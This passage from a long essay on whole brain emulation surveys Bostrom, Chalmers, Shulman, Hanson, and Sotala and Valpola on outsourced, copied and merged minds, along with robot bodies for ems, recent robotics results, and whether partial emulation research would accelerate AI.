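Bostrom admits that the third premise could be false. A mathematics module might work well only with the language module it developed alongside, and both might need a matching executive module, which would make outsourcing almost unworkable. The recordings that found choice-related activity across much of the mouse brain give some support to this possibility. But they don't show that the arrangement is efficient, and Bostrom worries that human-like minds are the best design only for biological neurons.

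He also considers whether competition might preserve music, humour and play, since evolution produced them. Young animals play to learn skills, but an operator can copy an adult em that already has them. Much human display may have evolved to advertise qualities that others can't easily check, such as health or powerful friends. Ems could instead hire auditors to examine their records or test them in simulated situations. This is a good reason to doubt that display would protect the arts, but it is less persuasive about humour and friendship, which also help people work together.

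Bostrom points to overfishing, pollution and arms races as coordination problems that governments have failed to solve, despite the large benefits they would share from solving them. Human cloning is a better precedent, since no scientist is known to have cloned a person, although researchers cloned a sheep in 1996. But a country that gave up human cloning lost very little income, whereas one that banned outsourced minds might fall behind its rivals within months.

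Scott Alexander is more confident than Bostrom about the outcome. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he worries that editing workers would remove everything unproductive, including love and art. He then wonders whether new minds might arise from patterns in the economy itself, as organisms arose from chemistry, though he calls this idea "total crackpottery". It does expose a gap in the pessimistic story. Even if all four premises hold, they show only that human-like minds would break up, not that the resulting network would lack consciousness.

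### Why gradual replacement is only partly reassuring

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that replacing a brain's parts need not end its owner's experience. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines tiny devices that replace a person's neurons one at a time. Each device responds to every input exactly as the old neuron did, so the person behaves as before and still says that she is conscious.

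Her experience could vanish at a single step, fade gradually or stay as it was. If it vanished at a single step, one neuron, or even a small part of one, would make the difference between a full mental life and none. Chalmers thinks this extremely unlikely. If it faded, she might at some point see only in black and white while sincerely describing colours, even though nothing was wrong with her reasoning. He also finds this hard to take seriously, and concludes that her experience would most probably stay as it was.

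Some blind people with damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. However, a simple test reveals their blindness. A person with perfect replacements would pass every test, which makes the supposed error much stranger.

The argument applies only while the new parts are what Chalmers calls "functional duplicates" of the old ones. But a rented executive module is worth paying for because it makes different decisions. Once the person's decisions and reports change, her experience could change too, without her being mistaken about it. The argument then doesn't rule out her experience fading.

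A module that produces the same outputs by a different method is a harder case. Suppose a firm replaces someone's visual cortex with a trained network that sends identical signals to the rest of the brain. The remaining neurons behave as before, and she still describes what she sees, so the reasoning against fading seems to apply. If the firm repeats this with larger and larger modules, eventually a single module replaces the whole brain and only has to match the person's outward behaviour, which makes it a simulation in the roadmap's sense. Chalmers holds that the same pattern of causes produces the same experience, but the original pattern is now gone. Nobody knows how large a module someone could safely replace in this way.

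Buyers in a market would choose modules by their results and would have no reason to care how they work inside. Chalmers predicts that most people will accept partial uploading as safe once their friends have done it and seem normal. But those friends would seem just as normal after swaps that his argument doesn't cover.

### Copies that accept deletion

A change in how ems treat their own copies could come much sooner than outsourcing, because it requires only a working emulation, not detailed knowledge of the brain's modules. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related ems who are each willing to die for the group's shared aims, much as worker bees die for a hive.

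A superorganism's members would willingly serve as spurs (short-lived copies made for a single task) or as subjects in trials of edits, roles that self-interested ems might resist. Shulman thinks using a fresh copy for each short task could increase output severalfold. A superorganism also doesn't need patents to stop copies of an improved worker from making unauthorized copies of themselves, because they have no wish to multiply at the group's expense.

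Loyalty would also be easier to check. Members could test one saved copy in staged situations until they trusted its motives, then copy it as many times as they liked and replace each copy before experience changed its values.

Shulman argues that some people already hold views that would make them suitable founders. Some believe they survive as long as someone psychologically continuous with them does. Others would accept death for a cause, and could do so many times if other copies carried on their work. He cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives being destroyed and rebuilt elsewhere. In a 2020 follow-up that asked about uploading, about 27% leaned towards survival and 54% towards death. A minority is enough, because employers could copy whoever agrees. Even an em who cares only about her own future copies has a reason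 to make them care about one another, since she cares about them equally.

How much a group gains by accepting deletion depends on how long its copies live. Suppose a law firm needs 1,000 copies of the lawyer in its busiest month and 100 in each of the other eleven. If 900 accept deletion when the work runs out, the firm pays for 175 copy-years, or $350,000. If all 1,000 insist on running at full speed all year, it pays $2 million. The 900 could instead retire by running at a thousandth of normal speed. If storage costs fell in the same proportion, this would add less than $2,000 to the $350,000, and the firm could return them to full speed the following year.

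Slow retirement becomes expensive when copies work for only an hour. An employer who replaces one worker every hour creates 8,760 retired copies a year. At $2 each per year, their upkeep comes to about $17,500, nearly nine times the cost of the worker on duty. Shulman's argument is therefore much stronger for very short jobs than for ordinary careers.

He also gives a military example. Two powers each have weapons that would destroy the other in a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Self-interested individuals would be horrified by those odds. A superorganism would regard the losses much as it regards routine deletion, provided it could replace its members. At Hanson's rate of one doubling a month, the surviving tenth would restore the population in a little over three months.

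Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values is harder than Shulman supposes. Evolution and human institutions have produced strong loyalty within bodies, teams and some firms, but much less within species and nations. A mind's values may not be separate enough from the rest of the mind to be copied on their own. If different parts of a large group adapt to different work, their values may drift apart, and finding and correcting the differences could take substantial resources. Shared values also do not guarantee coordination, because people who want the same thing can still misunderstand one another.

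Hanson thinks that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits. An em can agree before copying that a copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer cover its expenses. Ems would need property rights anyway to protect them from theft by other clans, and extending those rights to dealings within a clan would take little extra effort.

This is a strong reply to the idea that superorganisms would grow until one of them ran the world, but it is weaker against smaller superorganisms. A contract needs someone to enforce it if the copy changes its mind, which is unnecessary when the copy wants to honour it. Hanson accepts that workers copied from the same trained em would agree on values more easily, but he sees no reason for this to produce much more coordination at larger scales.

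Hanson's best objection is that a superorganism that keeps reverting to one trusted copy loses whatever its other members have learned. Bostrom suggests starting with one very versatile person and training different copies as accountants, engineers and so on. The group would then have many skills, though all its members would share the same talents. A group that could combine its members' experience in one mind would avoid much of Hanson's objection.

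### Linking and merging minds

*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) examines how minds might be joined. A merged mind might notice a connection between economics and physics that neither an economist nor a physicist could see alone, because neither would know what to ask the other. Merging could also build trust, since each party could inspect the other's goals, and it would remove the temptation to leave the work to someone else.

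Their proposals range from adding links between living brains to joining two emulations in software. The table includes merging copies of the same person, which would answer Hanson's objection most directly.

| Step | What engineers would do | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Link two living brains | Add millions of artificial connections | Which areas to connect, and how the brains learn to use the links |
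| Add an exocortex (an artificial extension of the cortex) | Connect it to one brain and let the two learn together | How cortex learns, and how its areas compete for attention |
| Use a standard interface | Train many exocortices to exchange a common code | A code that different brains can learn |
| Link two different emulations | Add the connections in software | Which parts of the two brains correspond |
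| Merge copies of one person | Combine the changes since they separated | The update rules, and how new memories interfere |
| Share a skill without its owner's values | Copy part of one mind into another | Where the skill is stored, and whether it can be separated from preferences |

The exocortex would work only if the cortex runs a fairly uniform algorithm, as Smigrodzki also believed. Sotala and Valpola cite experiments in which surgeons redirected visual signals to the hearing area of young animals' brains, and the area developed responses to vision. They also describe people who learned a limited form of sight through a device that turned images into touch on the tongue. These results support the idea that the cortex is flexible, but building an extension would require knowing its learning rules in more detail.

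The hardware is also far off. About 200 million fibres connect the brain's two halves, and Sotala and Valpola think that merging two minds would take at least millions of connections. Today's electrodes reach only thousands of neurons. Nobody has built a physical exocortex, though Sotala and Valpola expected one to arrive before full uploading, and it still might.

They reason that since cutting the fibres between a brain's halves produces two minds, connecting two brains should produce one. But it is not certain that cutting the fibres does produce two minds. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients whose fibres had been cut. Both could report an object anywhere in view, using either hand or speech, though they couldn't compare objects on opposite sides of their visual field. Pinto's team argued that the surgery had split the patients' perception but not their consciousness.

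Connecting two brains may not merge them. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born joined at the head in 2006, have a bridge of tissue between their thalamuses, which are relay centres deep in the brain. Their family and doctors have reported that each can sense some of what the other sees or tastes. They are still two people with different personalities, even though their brains have been connected since before birth.

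Sotala and Valpola say that once two minds are in software, connecting them is more a computing problem than a biological one. Adding a link between two simulated neurons is easy, but someone has to decide which neurons to link. This could be very hard for two strangers, but it takes almost no work for copies of one person, because every neuron in one copy has a counterpart in the other.

Suppose a synapse had strength 1.0 when two copies separated, and one copy's experience then raised it to 1.3 while the other's lowered it to 0.9. The simplest way to merge them is to add both changes to the original strength, which gives 1.2. If each copy altered a random 1% of its synapses, only about 1% of the synapses changed in one copy would also have changed in the other. Changes from real memories would probably overlap more than that, and new synapses would have no counterpart in the other copy.

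Machine learning gives some reason to hope that merging copies could work. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues took several neural networks that had each received slightly different further training from the same starting network, and averaged their weights. The averaged network often performed better than the best individual one. Nobody knows whether this would work for brains, and the method tends to fail when the networks have become too different. If it worked for copies separated for a day, a clan could merge its members every night, and Hanson's objection about lost learning would largely disappear.

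Sotala and Valpola expect strong selection in favour of minds willing to lose their separate identities. Since copying lets a slightly better worker take over a whole profession, even a 0.1% gain from merging would put those who want to remain separate at a serious disadvantage. At the extreme, groups would share nearly all their knowledge and differ only in their goals.

That outcome depends on being able to transfer knowledge without transferring values. It also requires trust, since an enemy could prepare a mind with hidden flaws and offer it for merging.

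### Hanson's case for human-like software

In *Can Human-Like Software Win?* (2017), Hanson questioned the common belief that human-like minds must eventually lose to other software. He argued that much of computers' apparent advantage comes from their hardware, which improves quickly while brains stay the same. Once the software in brains runs on the same machines as other software, only its quality matters. Human-like software also benefits from fitting language, firms, law and government, which people have spent thousands of years building around minds like their own.

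Critics say that human-like software is hard to understand, hard to modify and difficult to scale up. Hanson replies that familiar software has the same faults. When he polled his Twitter followers, only a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly to the kinds people write now. Most of those who expected it to lose were counting on new kinds of software not yet seen, which would start with no institutions adapted to them. A poll of one economist's followers is weak evidence about the future, but it supports his point that many people assume large changes rather than identify a particular weakness.

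Later developments have weakened his argument about language. AI language models now write contracts, answer email and work alongside people in firms, although they learned to fit human institutions from text people had written, not by copying a brain. The legal advantage may last longer. Courts hold people responsible, and only people can vote or hold office, so a legislature could keep favouring human-like minds even after they stopped being the most productive.

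A reader of Hanson's post thought employers would remove mental functions from ems anyway, since a help-line worker, for example, would do better without a sense of insult. Another reader answered that when single cells joined to form bodies, they kept much of their old machinery and used it for new purposes. That is true of most cells, but mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, are an exception. They descend from free-living bacteria that probably had more than a thousand genes, and human mitochondria have 37. A complicated part that joins a larger system can be preserved or reduced to a single job, depending on what the system can supply.

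Hanson accepts that our descendants will probably change a great deal, but he disagrees with Bostrom partly about how bad that would be. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, he compares people who reject such a future to parents who disown their children, and asks them to study their descendants' lives closely before rejecting them. This advice makes sense for ems who have friends and enjoy their work, but it doesn't help if nobody is conscious, because then nobody has a point of view to study.

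### Families, firms, votes and contracts

These scenarios would put different strains on institutions that assume one mind per person. Bostrom and Shulman discuss only some of these institutions, so several entries in the table extend their reasoning.

| | Hanson's ems | Bostrom's outsourced minds | Shulman's superorganisms | Sotala and Valpola's merged minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | A clan of separate people who trust one another | No clear unit, since each mind rents parts from many suppliers | The superorganism | Anyone who shares enough memories |
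| Firm | Teams drawn from several clans | A network of module suppliers | Workers who share the firm's aims | One mind may replace a team |
| Vote | Weighted by speed | Unclear which part should vote | Identical copies vote alike | One vote or several |
| Contract | Agreed before copying and enforced by law | Backed by audits of records and code | Needed mainly between groups | May not survive a merger or split |

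Voting is the most immediate problem, because one em could win an election by copying itself. Commenters in *Superintelligence 18* suggested giving each family of copies a single vote and making it pay for its own members. That removes the reward for copying, but it leaves a dissenting copy with no protection from its family. The proposal's defender added an agency to rescue mistreated copies and a yearly quota of copies allowed to become independent, tied to economic growth. Another commenter asked how a law could forbid a family from abusing a member it was free to delete, and nobody had a good answer.

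Outsourcing could distort votes less visibly. If a million emulated minds rented the same executive module, its supplier could influence all their votes without creating any new voters.

A contract depends on the person who signed it still existing when it has to be fulfilled. Sotala and Valpola ask whether a merged mind must keep the promises of both its predecessors, and who owes the debt if it signs a contract and then splits. They also ask whether forced merging would amount to murder. Without proposing a particular law, they raise the option of restricting merging so that competition doesn't push everyone into it, but they doubt that a ban would work if merging were very profitable and hard to detect.

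Hanson would rely mainly on property rights and a legal system that very different minds could all accept. In his view, people needn't share their descendants' values as long as both sides settle disputes peacefully and keep their agreements. Such a system protects humans only while the strongest parties have a reason to obey the law.

In 2004, Bostrom wanted a far more ambitious, globally coordinated policy to change which kinds of mind reproduce most successfully. A government could, for example, tax stripped-down minds and subsidise those that still enjoy their lives. It would have to act everywhere, or the untaxed minds would outgrow the rest. Bostrom calls a single authority at the highest level a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* explains that it could be a democracy containing many independent groups with different goals.

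Bostrom notes that if the law bans deleting ems without their consent, ordinary employers must keep paying for workers they no longer need. Superorganisms avoid this cost because their members volunteer to be deleted. A law meant to protect individual ems could therefore speed up the spread of minds that place little value on their own survival, unless it also limited what copies could consent to.

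Shulman thinks superorganisms might help solve the coordination problem they create. Two rival states could form joint inspection teams from copies that each side trusts, let them search everywhere, and then restore them to an earlier saved state so they couldn't pass on military secrets. A government could staff a police force in the same way, with billions of copies of one loyal officer, and Shulman warns that this could make a dictatorship permanent. Bostrom adds that a leader could fool inspectors who rely on lie detectors by ordering a violation and then erasing the memory of the order.

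Shulman's more modest proposal is to choose, test and train the earliest ems very carefully, so that any superorganisms descended from them start with decent values. This could begin without a treaty, but the first developers would need enough of a lead over their rivals to reject a productive candidate whose values worried them.

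## Robot bodies for emulated minds

An emulated mind needs a substitute for a body. A living brain constantly receives signals from the eyes, ears, skin, muscles and gut, and hormones reach it through the blood. In 1994 Hanson expected an upload with no connection to the world to go crazy or attempt suicide. He expected much the same of uploads that were modeled with important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion.

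### What the brain expects

Sensory deprivation experiments suggest he was right about the need for input. In the early 1950s, researchers at McGill University paid students to lie on a bed wearing translucent goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs. Few lasted more than two or three days, and many hallucinated. The students could still feel the bed and their own breathing, so an emulation with no input at all would be much worse off.

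Losing movement seems easier to bear than losing sensation. People with locked-in syndrome are almost completely paralysed but can usually see, hear and feel. In a 2011 survey by Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues, 47 of 65 patients said they were happy, though unhappy patients may have been less willing to reply.

How closely the substitute has to match the original body is disputed. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Bostrom and Sandberg's test for simulation, when applied to an embodied nervous system, covers the future state of the body as well as the brain. An employer of emulated workers could accept a much looser match. Zanichelli and colleagues set out the case for a close match: a person's motor skills fit their own limbs, and body chemistry constantly affects mood and drives. However, people who lose limbs or organs, or have an inner ear replaced, keep their memories and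 personality.

In Supply Side Liberal's *Embodiment*, the economist Miles Kimball advises anyone who wants to be frozen and later emulated to preserve the whole body, because the gut contains a large network of neurons and the brain senses the body's internal state. Hanson replied that ems will want models of these parts too, but that a generic version might do, and that freezing only the head is much cheaper. Thyroid treatment gives some support to the idea that a generic version might do. A severe lack of thyroid hormone can cause depression and occasionally psychosis, and doctors treat it with a standard pill, adjusting only the dose.

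### Dourado's objection

The economist Eli Dourado, in *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, argues that no substitute will be good enough. Human minds evolved for life as foragers and already cope badly with desks and processed food. Disembodied existence would be a far bigger change, and for every environmental factor that engineers control, there may be thousands they have never considered. He accepts that copying a mind may be possible, but he thinks the result would be "the experience of watching a human mind go rapidly insane" and would not provide cheap labour.

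Dourado suggests that people cope badly with modern life, and as evidence he says that 15% of people in developed countries are severely depressed. But 15% is roughly the share who have a depressive episode at some point in their lives, so most people cope better than he implies.

He also counts the factors in the environment, when he should count the signals that reach the brain. The environment can affect the brain only through its nerves, its blood supply and physical conditions such as temperature. Engineers could record those signals in living volunteers and reproduce them without knowing what caused each one. This would be a large job, particularly for the blood, but a finite one. Hanson told io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that superb virtual surroundings would cost little compared with running the brain.

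Dourado doubts that later attempts would go much better than the first, if ethics allowed them at all. The ethical doubt is serious because the early copies might suffer badly. The practical doubt is weaker because operators could compare many versions of the virtual body, starting each from the same saved state. Copies that run for only an hour would also have little time to break down. His objection is most convincing for the first few emulations and for ems meant to live for years.

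### Hanson's 7-millimetre worker

Simple bodies would be enough for some jobs. Hanson thought uploads with crude eyes and fingers could write novels or do mathematics. He proposed very small bodies for fast uploads that want a physical body.

Suppose a body keeps its shape while its height L changes. Muscle force depends on the muscle's cross-section, so it grows as L², while mass grows as L³. A limb's acceleration therefore varies as 1/L. The limb also has to travel a distance proportional to L, so the time it takes is

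t ∝ √(distance / acceleration) ∝ √(L / (1/L)) = L

A robot body half as tall as a human's would complete each movement in half the time, so a mind running at twice human speed would find it about as responsive as a human finds their own body. In a rough parallel, smaller animals with faster metabolisms can generally see a light flicker at higher rates, according to research described in Reducing Suffering's *Do Smaller Animals Have Faster Subjective Experiences?*

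Hanson assumed that a brain needs 10¹⁵ instructions a second and 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory at human speed. For a mind 260 times faster, the figures work out as follows:

- Height: 1.8 metres / 260 ≈ 7 millimetres.
- Computing: 10¹⁵ × 260 = 2.6 × 10¹⁷ instructions a second.
- Brain cavity: 1,200 cubic centimetres / 260³ ≈ 0.07 cubic millimetres.
- Energy: 16 watts / (2.6 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per instruction.

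The last two figures depend on the nanomechanical computers that the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1992, which would calculate with moving parts a few atoms wide. To fit the memory into the cavity, each bit must occupy a cube at most about 4 nanometres across, before allowing any room for processors. The energy figure is about 20,000 times the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit at room temperature, so no law of physics rules it out. But nobody has built such a computer, and according to Hanson on Overcoming Bias, Richard Jones doubts that familiar design principles work for tiny chemical systems.

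The table compares Hanson's figure with Nvidia's H100 chips, which draw up to 700 watts each. It counts only arithmetic and memory, not the delays between chips, which would make the 260-fold versions very hard to run.

| Brain model | Speed | Hardware | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's, 10¹⁵ instructions a second | 260 times human | Nanomechanical computer | 16 watts |
| The same | Human | 1,600 H100s, to hold the memory | 1.1 megawatts |
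| The same | 260 times human | 3,900 H100s | 2.7 megawatts |
| Five-compartment neurons | Human | 32,000 H100s, to hold the memory | 23 megawatts |
| The same | 260 times human | 1.4 million H100s | 1 gigawatt |

Even with Drexler's computers, cooling would be difficult. A body this small has about 0.3 square centimetres of skin. If it lost heat only by radiation, its surface would have to reach about 1,500°C. Hanson saw the problem and wrote that such uploads would "glow like Tinkerbell" in air or might live underwater. He also suggested reversible computers, which waste less energy but work more slowly for their size. He imagined billions of these uploads living in one high-rise, given enough power and cooling. Each billion would use 16 gigawatts, about the output of 16 large nuclear reactors.

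*The Age of Em* gives its typical thousandfold em a body about a millimetre tall, though by the rule above it would be nearer 2 millimetres. Even at that height, Hanson's 1994 memory figure would leave about one cubic nanometre for each bit, or roughly 200 atoms if the memory were made of diamond. The brain almost certainly wouldn't fit, so it would have to be outside the body.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias thought the 2-millimetre worker rested on too many assumptions. Engineers might make a normal-sized body faster, for example, or fast bosses might need no body and just send emails. Hanson answered that the link between speed and size is "based on very basic physics" and applies only to ems that want natural control of a body. He is right about the physics, because a full-sized hand that normally moves at 2 metres a second would have to move at 520, faster than sound, to keep up with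 a mind sped up 260 times. But the point about emails is a good one, because few managers need to handle objects. The commenter also asked why tiny bodies should arrive before engineers learn to take minds apart. Hanson's scenario needs that order, and he gave no particular reason to expect it.

### Carrying the brain or operating from a distance

With today's hardware, early emulations would have to run in a data centre and operate their robots over a network. NVIDIA's new reference humanoid is 1.40 metres tall, weighs 40 kilograms and carries a Jetson Thor computer, according to NDTV Profit's *NVIDIA's Latest Robotics Breakthrough Aims To Take Humanoid Robots From Simulation* (2026). That computer has 128 gigabytes of memory, about a twenty-thousandth of what the five-compartment brain needs.

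If T is the longest delay the em can tolerate in its own time, k is its speed relative to a person's and v is the speed of the signal, the greatest distance is

d = v × T / (2k)

The 2 is there because the signal has to travel both ways. In the table, T is 0.2 seconds, roughly how long a person takes to react to something they see.

| Speed of the em | Delay allowed | Distance by radio | Distance by optical fibre |
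|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 200 milliseconds | 30,000 km | 20,000 km |
| 10 times human | 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |
| 1,000 times human | 0.2 milliseconds | 30 km | 20 km |

Hanson's limit of 15 kilometres for thousandfold ems is half the radio figure because he allows only a tenth of a second.

No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so a human-speed em could in principle operate a robot almost anywhere. In practice, cameras, motors and network equipment use up some of the delay the em can tolerate. In 2001 Jacques Marescaux and colleagues in New York used a surgical robot to remove a patient's gallbladder in Strasbourg, with a delay of about 155 milliseconds. The delay adds to the operator's own reaction time. At the distances in the table, the em would take twice as long as usual to respond, so it could stack boxes but would be too slow to catch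 one.

Very fast ems are badly suited to operating full-sized robots, even nearby ones. To an em running a thousand times faster than a human, a camera that takes 60 pictures a second would show a new one every 17 subjective seconds, and a half-second reach would seem to last more than eight minutes. The em would also cost about a thousand times as much to run as one at human speed, but the robot's arm would move no faster. Hanson told io9 that ems would run at speeds suited to what they control, with fast ones managing tiny factories and slow ones steering supertankers.

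Remote operation has another advantage. In a passage quoted on Econlib, Hanson suggests that ems in physical jobs could use interchangeable bodies, so a broken robot need not end a career. But the link to the robot can fail, or an intruder can take it over. In 1994, Hanson thought some uploads would prefer to carry their brains in skulls rigged to self-destruct if someone broke in.

### Refitting or replacing the motor system

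An em that received a robot body would have to learn to use it. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment by Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi to show how closely motor skills fit a particular body. Volunteers reached for targets while holding a robot arm that pushed their hands off course. After a few hundred movements, they reached straight again. When the push stopped, they veered the opposite way for a while. The experiment also shows that people adjust quickly to a limb that behaves differently.

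People can even learn to use an extra body part. In 2021 Paulina Kieliba and colleagues gave volunteers a robotic second thumb, which they controlled with their toes. Within five days they could use it to pick up and carry several objects in one hand. An emulation with working update rules could presumably learn to use an extra body part too.

Some bodies would be too strange for this. If Hanson's 7-millimetre worker tried to walk at a person's usual speed of 1.4 metres a second, each stride would need a downward pull nearly 60 times stronger than gravity, so the worker would fly off the ground and its motor habits would be useless. An engineer could speed up learning in the cerebellum, or replace the cerebellum with one trained on the new body, without understanding how the em thinks.

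An easier approach is to leave the em's brain alone and let an ordinary robot controller handle the movement, much as the virtual fly's controller handled its legs. *北京人形发布通用全身控制模型 推动人形机器人迈向真实作业* (Zhao, 2026) describes an existing controller of this kind, from Beijing's humanoid robot centre, that keeps the purpose of a human movement but changes the robot's posture and footing to suit its load and the ground. An em could move a familiar virtual body while such a controller adapted each movement to the robot. The operator would need to read only the em's intended movements, which researchers can already partly decode in paralysed patients.

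The em could also give instructions in words, which requires no neuroscience. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the American robot maker Figure, describes a layered system that would suit this arrangement. The lowest layer, S0, learned in more than 200,000 parallel simulations. Above it, a network called System 1 takes in data from every sensor and controls every joint. According to The Decoder, System 1 runs 200 times a second, while a separate System 2 handles language and planning. The em could take System 2's place.

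Once a controller moves the robot body, the employer has a reason to shrink the em's own motor system. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, so removing much of it could save a lot of computing. But the cerebellum also contributes to language and emotion, so this might impair the judgement the employer wanted.

### What robots can do in late 2026

Hanson expected uploads to do much of the world's physical work because human brains are so good at dealing with physical things. General AI models have begun to do physical work too. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., 2026) describes AMP1, a system Apple researchers built to let such a model control robot arms directly. The model looks at camera images, writes code to move the arm, checks what happened and tries again. It had no demonstrations to learn from and no ready-made grasping routines.

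With Claude Opus 5.5 controlling the arm, AMP1 succeeded in 104 of 108 real trials across 12 tasks, such as sorting tools and nesting cups. Two leading models built specifically for robots succeeded in 49 and 30. The comparison was slightly uneven because AMP1 could recover when a collision stopped the arm, while the same fault ended the other models' trials. Without that ability, AMP1 still succeeded 94 times.

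Some of the model's solutions look very much like the judgement an em was supposed to supply. It used a wooden spoon to tip an out-of-reach bottle closer, and when a bowl was too wide to grip, it slid a plate into position and pushed the bowl onto the plate. Most of the ability came from the general model. On a simulated benchmark, the same set-up succeeded 82.8% of the time with Opus 5.5 and 35.2% with the older Opus 4.5. Replacing the camera images with written descriptions cut Opus 5.5's score to 36.8%. An em supervising a robot would probably also need to see through the robot's cameras rather than rely on written descriptions.

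AMP1's main weakness is speed. A successful trial took 280 seconds on average, and the robot spent 211 of them waiting for the model's output. Bagherieh and colleagues call such systems "not yet practical" because of this delay. They expect cheaper models and reusable code to shorten it.

Whole-body work in ordinary homes is less reliable. Figure tested its newer Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes the robot had never entered, asking it to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds. Levi's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* reports that it completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. The same model without pretraining on recordings of human behaviour completed about 9%. Tencent Tech's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains that a partly finished job or a single safety intervention counted as failure. Figure had already trained the model on these three chores elsewhere, so the trials don't show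 how it would handle a new chore.

Factories are easier because engineers can arrange them around the machine. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025. Most deployed ones follow scripts or a remote human operator, according to Epoch AI. In a ten-month pilot at BMW, a humanoid robot made by Figure, working behind extra safety barriers, moved more than 90,000 metal parts into position for welding.

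For now, robots still need human help with some physical work. 1X, which is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot, lets owners schedule a remote expert for tasks the robot can't manage alone. A human-speed em could replace that expert, working from a data centre. It would be most useful for tasks where the robot can't pause for minutes to plan, such as helping a frail person out of bed.

Hanson noted in 1994 that early uploads would lack good bodies, so janitors' jobs should be safe for longer than programmers'. AI is following much the same order, as it is already strong at programming while robots still fail at many household chores. But robots will probably have decades to improve before anyone emulates a person. An em should then easily find a good body, though the robot's own controller may be able to run that body without the em.

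## Would partial brain models produce artificial intelligence first?

General AI models have begun to do work that Hanson expected of uploads, although nobody has emulated a person. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that research on emulation could speed up AI further. It describes a finished emulation of a decent person as desirable, because it would combine human values with the speed of software. But it argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would help AI developers without producing a person, and that a project that makes progress will most likely end up in that range.

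### From a partial copy to an AI system

The argument starts from the premise that an emulation has many separate elements, such as neuron models, update rules and the organisation of each region. Intelligence depends on many of these, and software that reproduces only some of them is called a partial brain emulation. In the article, the term also covers an accurate long-term model of a single neuron and the tools for making such models.

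The elements also differ greatly in difficulty. Researchers can reach the surface of the cortex much more easily than the brainstem. A spike lasts a millisecond, while changes in a cell's gene activity can take hours. Some elements will therefore work years before others. The article considers the alternative that a project spends 95% of its time building a scanner and then gets all its data at once, but finds this implausible.

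In the last step, methods spread from brain emulation projects to AI companies, which have more money and engineers and are practised at turning half-understood mechanisms into products. Once a method works for modelling a small piece of cortex, these companies could copy the model, enlarge it and train it on data of their choice.

A made-up example shows how strongly these steps favour partial results. Suppose an emulation needs ten elements, and a project has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right. The project has an 11% chance of getting all ten (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11) but a 99% chance of getting at least five. Real elements are not independent, because one good microscope helps with several of them, so the chance of getting all ten would be higher. The argument also assumes that five elements would be useful to an AI company, which this calculation doesn't establish.

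A single secret project might avoid the leak, but according to the article, so large an effort probably couldn't be kept secret for so many years. Another way to avoid it would be to copy the brain without learning anything about it. With a scanner that recorded every atom and a computer that could simulate them all, nobody would need a theory of neurons. But any affordable project has to simplify, which requires finding out which details matter. Similarly, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on the article, says that even the fastest computer available can't simulate the 1972 video game Pong in real time if it has to track every transistor.

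Some evidence supports the leakage step, since people do reuse brain data quickly. Programmers were using the male fly's map to play video games within a week of its release. But they were hobbyists doing it for fun, and there is no sign that the fly maps, the hippocampal implants or the model of mouse visual cortex have improved a leading AI system.

### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Teams building emulations will be tempted to use machine learning wherever they lack measurements. For example, a team that knows a brain's wiring but not its update rules could put an adjustable rule at every synapse and train the whole model until it behaves sensibly.

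*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that using training to find an emulation's learning rule makes the emulation more capable and less human. Many different rules would let a model learn useful things, but only a few match the rules in a human brain. Usefulness is also easy to score, while nobody has a good test for whether a mind learns in a human way. Training would therefore tend to find a rule that works, and would find the human one only by luck.

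The article describes a hypothetical model that is just like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges as its artificial learning rules take effect. If a wrong rule strengthened a preference, such as a liking for praise, by 0.1% an hour, the preference would change by less than 0.001% in a 30-second test but would be 2.7 times as strong after 1,000 hours (1.001¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7).

The fly demonstrations and the worm that walked in a fly's body support this part of the argument, because trained components supplied abilities that the wiring did not. A participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* worries that serious research could have the same problem. A flexible model of a biological system can fit the data very well and still be wrong, and a team might spend years adjusting parameters without learning which part of its explanation has failed.

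Machine learning does not always have this effect. The model of mouse visual cortex predicted responses to unfamiliar kinds of image, so its training had captured something real about the cortex. Training the model to match recorded neurons helped. If the team had instead trained it to recognise objects, it might have recognised them better but resembled the mouse less. The danger is therefore greatest where recordings are scarce, and recordings of slow changes in living human brains are extremely scarce.

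Another commenter on the article expects the first partial emulations to come from AI models trained on brain recordings, with little attention to the brain's wiring. These would imitate a person for some number of seconds, which might gradually increase. The article's author thinks a copy that lasts a minute would be about as useful as the language models that already exist. The author also thinks building such a copy from a connectome would be somewhat safer than training one on recordings.

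### Byrnes on the brain's learning and steering parts

Byrnes agrees that a project aiming for a complete human emulation would produce dangerous knowledge along the way, but he disagrees about connectomics, the mapping of brain wiring, which he has defended since 2023. He bases his view on a theory that divides the brain into parts that learn and parts that steer.

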